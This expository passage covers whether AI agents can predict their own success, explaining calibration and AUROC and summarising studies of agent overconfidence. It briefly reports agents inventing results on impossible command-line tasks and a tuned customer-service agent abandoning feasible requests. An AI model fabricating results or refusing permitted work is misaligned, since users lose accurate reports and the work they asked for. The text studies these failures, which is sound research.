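Negative introspection is the least accurate description of models. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, models missed many of their own failures, and recalled errors leave little internal trace. Training can reduce the failure rate. When Ren and colleagues rewarded two small models for labelling their uncertainty correctly on rewritten mathematical problems, the models also improved on factual questions, without losing accuracy. How far training can help depends on the type of error. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse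 questions that they would get wrong, and the models learned to refuse 82 per cent of the cases without a strong association but only 33 per cent of those with one. For the remaining errors, more training on the same activations may help less than a search engine, which gives the model new information, as the flow meter did for the monitor.

Training can also teach a model to recognise hard-looking questions instead of its own ignorance. Rubin and colleagues cite a finding by Tang and colleagues that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other information correlated with it, and that training on cases where researchers have altered the signal reduces this reliance. A designer who trains a model to say "I don't know" could test for this problem by removing a fact from the model's weights and checking whether its answer to "do you know?" changes for the same question.

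## An AI agent asked whether it will succeed at a task

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model writes, such as editing a file or running a test, and returns the results. This continues until the model declares the task finished. A user may want to know in advance whether the agent will succeed. That question concerns ability rather than facts, and two introspection principles apply to it:

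- Can p → K Can p: if the agent can do a task, it knows that it can.
- ¬Can p → K¬Can p: if the agent cannot do a task, it knows that it cannot.

If a planner's knowledge obeys S5, the second principle follows from the first. But an agent's beliefs about its own abilities can be false, so S5 does not apply, and we have to test the two principles separately.

### From "can" to a probability

An agent that fixes a certain bug in seven attempts out of ten is like the good darts player who sometimes misses. It can't guarantee success, but it would be odd to call it unable. Researchers therefore test a probabilistic version of both principles, in which the agent's estimate of its chance of success should be close to its real chance. Most experiments allow only one attempt per task, which isn't enough to measure the real chance, so researchers compare the agent's estimates with its results over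 many tasks.

The first of the two things they measure is calibration, which here means the match between an agent's estimates and its success rates. To compute the calibration error, we group tasks with similar estimates, find the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

The other is discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

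Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and both succeed on the same four:

| | Estimate for each success | Estimate for each failure | Average estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 90% | 80% | 84% | 0.52 | 1 |

Agent A correctly predicts how many tasks it will complete, but its estimates don't show which ones. Agent B's estimates perfectly separate the tasks it will complete from those it won't, but a user who took them literally would let it attempt all ten. B's fault is easier to repair, because a cutoff can correct it, while no cutoff can help with A. Once the user has seen some results, the rule "attempt a task only if the estimate is above 85 per cent" gives the right answer for B every time.

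### Predictions, contracts and long tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. The GPT and Claude models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-5.1, and Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.

In the first experiment, each model predicted whether it could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. Models with hidden reasoning had to answer without it, since they could otherwise have solved the problem before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the two apart, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

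In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row to solve a problem, each paying a dollar for a correct solution and charging a dollar for a wrong one. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined, with the earlier offers and results still in its prompt. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every offer or declining every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the problems it would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

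Even on the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was above 50 per cent, but some models learned to make better decisions. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. For the models whose profits rose, discrimination improved only slightly, and most of the gain came from declining more often. A model that declined at random would still have averaged zero, so declining more often helped only because the estimates already ranked the problems to some extent.

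In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing reported bugs in real software. A model could take up to 70 actions and estimated its chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly rose too. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the rest.

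### Asking the agent to look for bugs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks, which required changes to four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 of them. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Beforehand it could read the existing code but not run it, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change. A variant of the review prompted it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

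After reviewing the finished work, the Gemini agent gave an average estimate of 77 per cent, but only 22 per cent of the attempts had succeeded. Its average estimate before the work was 99 per cent. The table shows how far each model's average estimate exceeded its success rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Success rate | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
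| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 |

Seeing the finished work did not clearly improve discrimination. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it, although the sample is too small to show that the decline is real. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After it saw code that looked sound, its estimate was 82 per cent, but the code failed.

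Estimates fell during the work, with Claude's average dropping from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. The average fell at least as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the drop didn't help to identify the failures. The Sonnet models in the earlier experiment became more confident as they worked, but they were judging their own progress, while a separate agent did the judging here.

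Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For one small change that failed, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85 per cent chance of success, whereas the agent looking for bugs estimated 25 per cent after noticing that another part of the program would discard the new data.

However, GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones. The instruction made the model more pessimistic without helping it tell successes from failures, and a numerical correction to its ordinary estimates gave better calibration. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failures suggest that the search found real faults, but the differences could be due to chance.

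### Not knowing that one can't

Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70 per cent, while only 11 per cent of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30 per cent. If we read a high estimate as "I can" and a low one as "I can't", the agents often claimed an ability they lacked and seldom denied one they had. Overconfidence is therefore mainly a failure of negative introspection about ability.

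Agents rarely violate the positive principle, but this is only weak evidence that they know what they can do. Before starting work, the Gemini agent was almost certain of success on nearly every task, so it had little room to underestimate itself. Its confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which tasks it would complete (AUROC 0.53). When it succeeded, its belief "I can do this" was true by luck, like the monitor's belief about the valve when the sensor was stuck at the correct reading.

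### Is the estimate or the decision at fault?

An agent may attempt too many tasks because its estimates are too high, or because it doesn't act on them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold, at each level of profit so far, above which the model's estimate led it to accept a paid offer and below which it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They concluded that the models decided approximately rationally given their estimates, and that the estimates caused the poor results.

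The thresholds also show how a model weighs gains against losses. Let u(w) be the value it places on having a profit of w dollars. At the threshold it is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

t·u(w + 1) + (1 − t)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

If t is 70 per cent, losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which partly offset their overconfidence.

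The equation guarantees that u increases with profit for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. Barkan and colleagues count this increase, which they found for every model, as further evidence of rationality, but it adds nothing to the evidence from the thresholds themselves. The model also wrote its estimate just before its decision, in the same reply, which made it easy to keep the two consistent.

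On longer tasks, an agent can judge its situation correctly and still not act on that judgement. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it also stopped for the right reason without inventing a result in only 26. These tasks test whether the agent recognises that a task is impossible for anyone, not whether it knows the limits of its own ability. The results still show that better estimates alone may not be enough to change what an agent does.

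### Results on later models

Overconfidence persists in newer systems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving. For the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, it estimated its chance of success at 62 per cent on average, but it resolved only nine (10 per cent).

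Its ranking of the conjectures was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of 75 per cent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Since the model chose the conjectures, the study can't show how many it correctly left out as too hard.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, mostly on difficult questions that required searching the web. Average confidence halfway through was 77 per cent, but the success rate was 31 per cent. AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through but reached 0.85 at the end. Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction, since confidence in a line of search poorly predicts the result if the agent later abandons it. On command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less often, the three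 models tested already had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through.

### When to attempt, ask or stop

A designer can't assume that an agent will notice when a task is beyond it. It is safer to use the agent's estimates only to rank tasks, and to set the threshold for attempting one from the agent's past results on similar tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) proposes giving the model a record of its past attempts and their outcomes, and reports the largest advantage on coding and agent tasks.

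Training can also help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its attempt. The model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent recognised which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such training is therefore more useful for deciding whether to start a task than whether to abandon an attempt.

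When help is available, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule from the costs. Let q be the probability that the helper succeeds, γ the cost of asking, L the cost of a wrong result and C the cost of the agent's remaining steps. Asking is better than finishing alone if the agent's probability of success is below

q − γ/L + C/L.

Suppose q is 0.9, γ is 5, L is 100 and C is negligible. The agent should ask whenever its chance of success is below 85 per cent. If its real chance is 22 per cent, the expected loss is 78 if it finishes alone and 15 if it asks. But if the agent puts its chance at 99 per cent, it will not ask, so the rule needs corrected estimates.

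Current agents also handle missing information badly. According to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents that complete 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when given full information complete only 4 to 24 per cent when they have to decide whether to ask for what is missing.

The best time to stop depends on the task. In web research, Li and colleagues found that restarting after an attempt that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening midway. Confidence midway is more informative on command-line tasks, so earlier intervention may be worth testing there.

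Rewarding an agent only for stopping can make it give up too easily. Chen and colleagues adjusted the instructions and control program around an agent that handled customer requests, keeping whichever version stopped correctly most often on impossible requests. On new requests, that version was no better at stopping correctly, and the share of feasible requests it completed fell from 59 to 28 per cent. When they also selected for completing feasible requests, the resulting version still completed 59 per cent of the new feasible requests.
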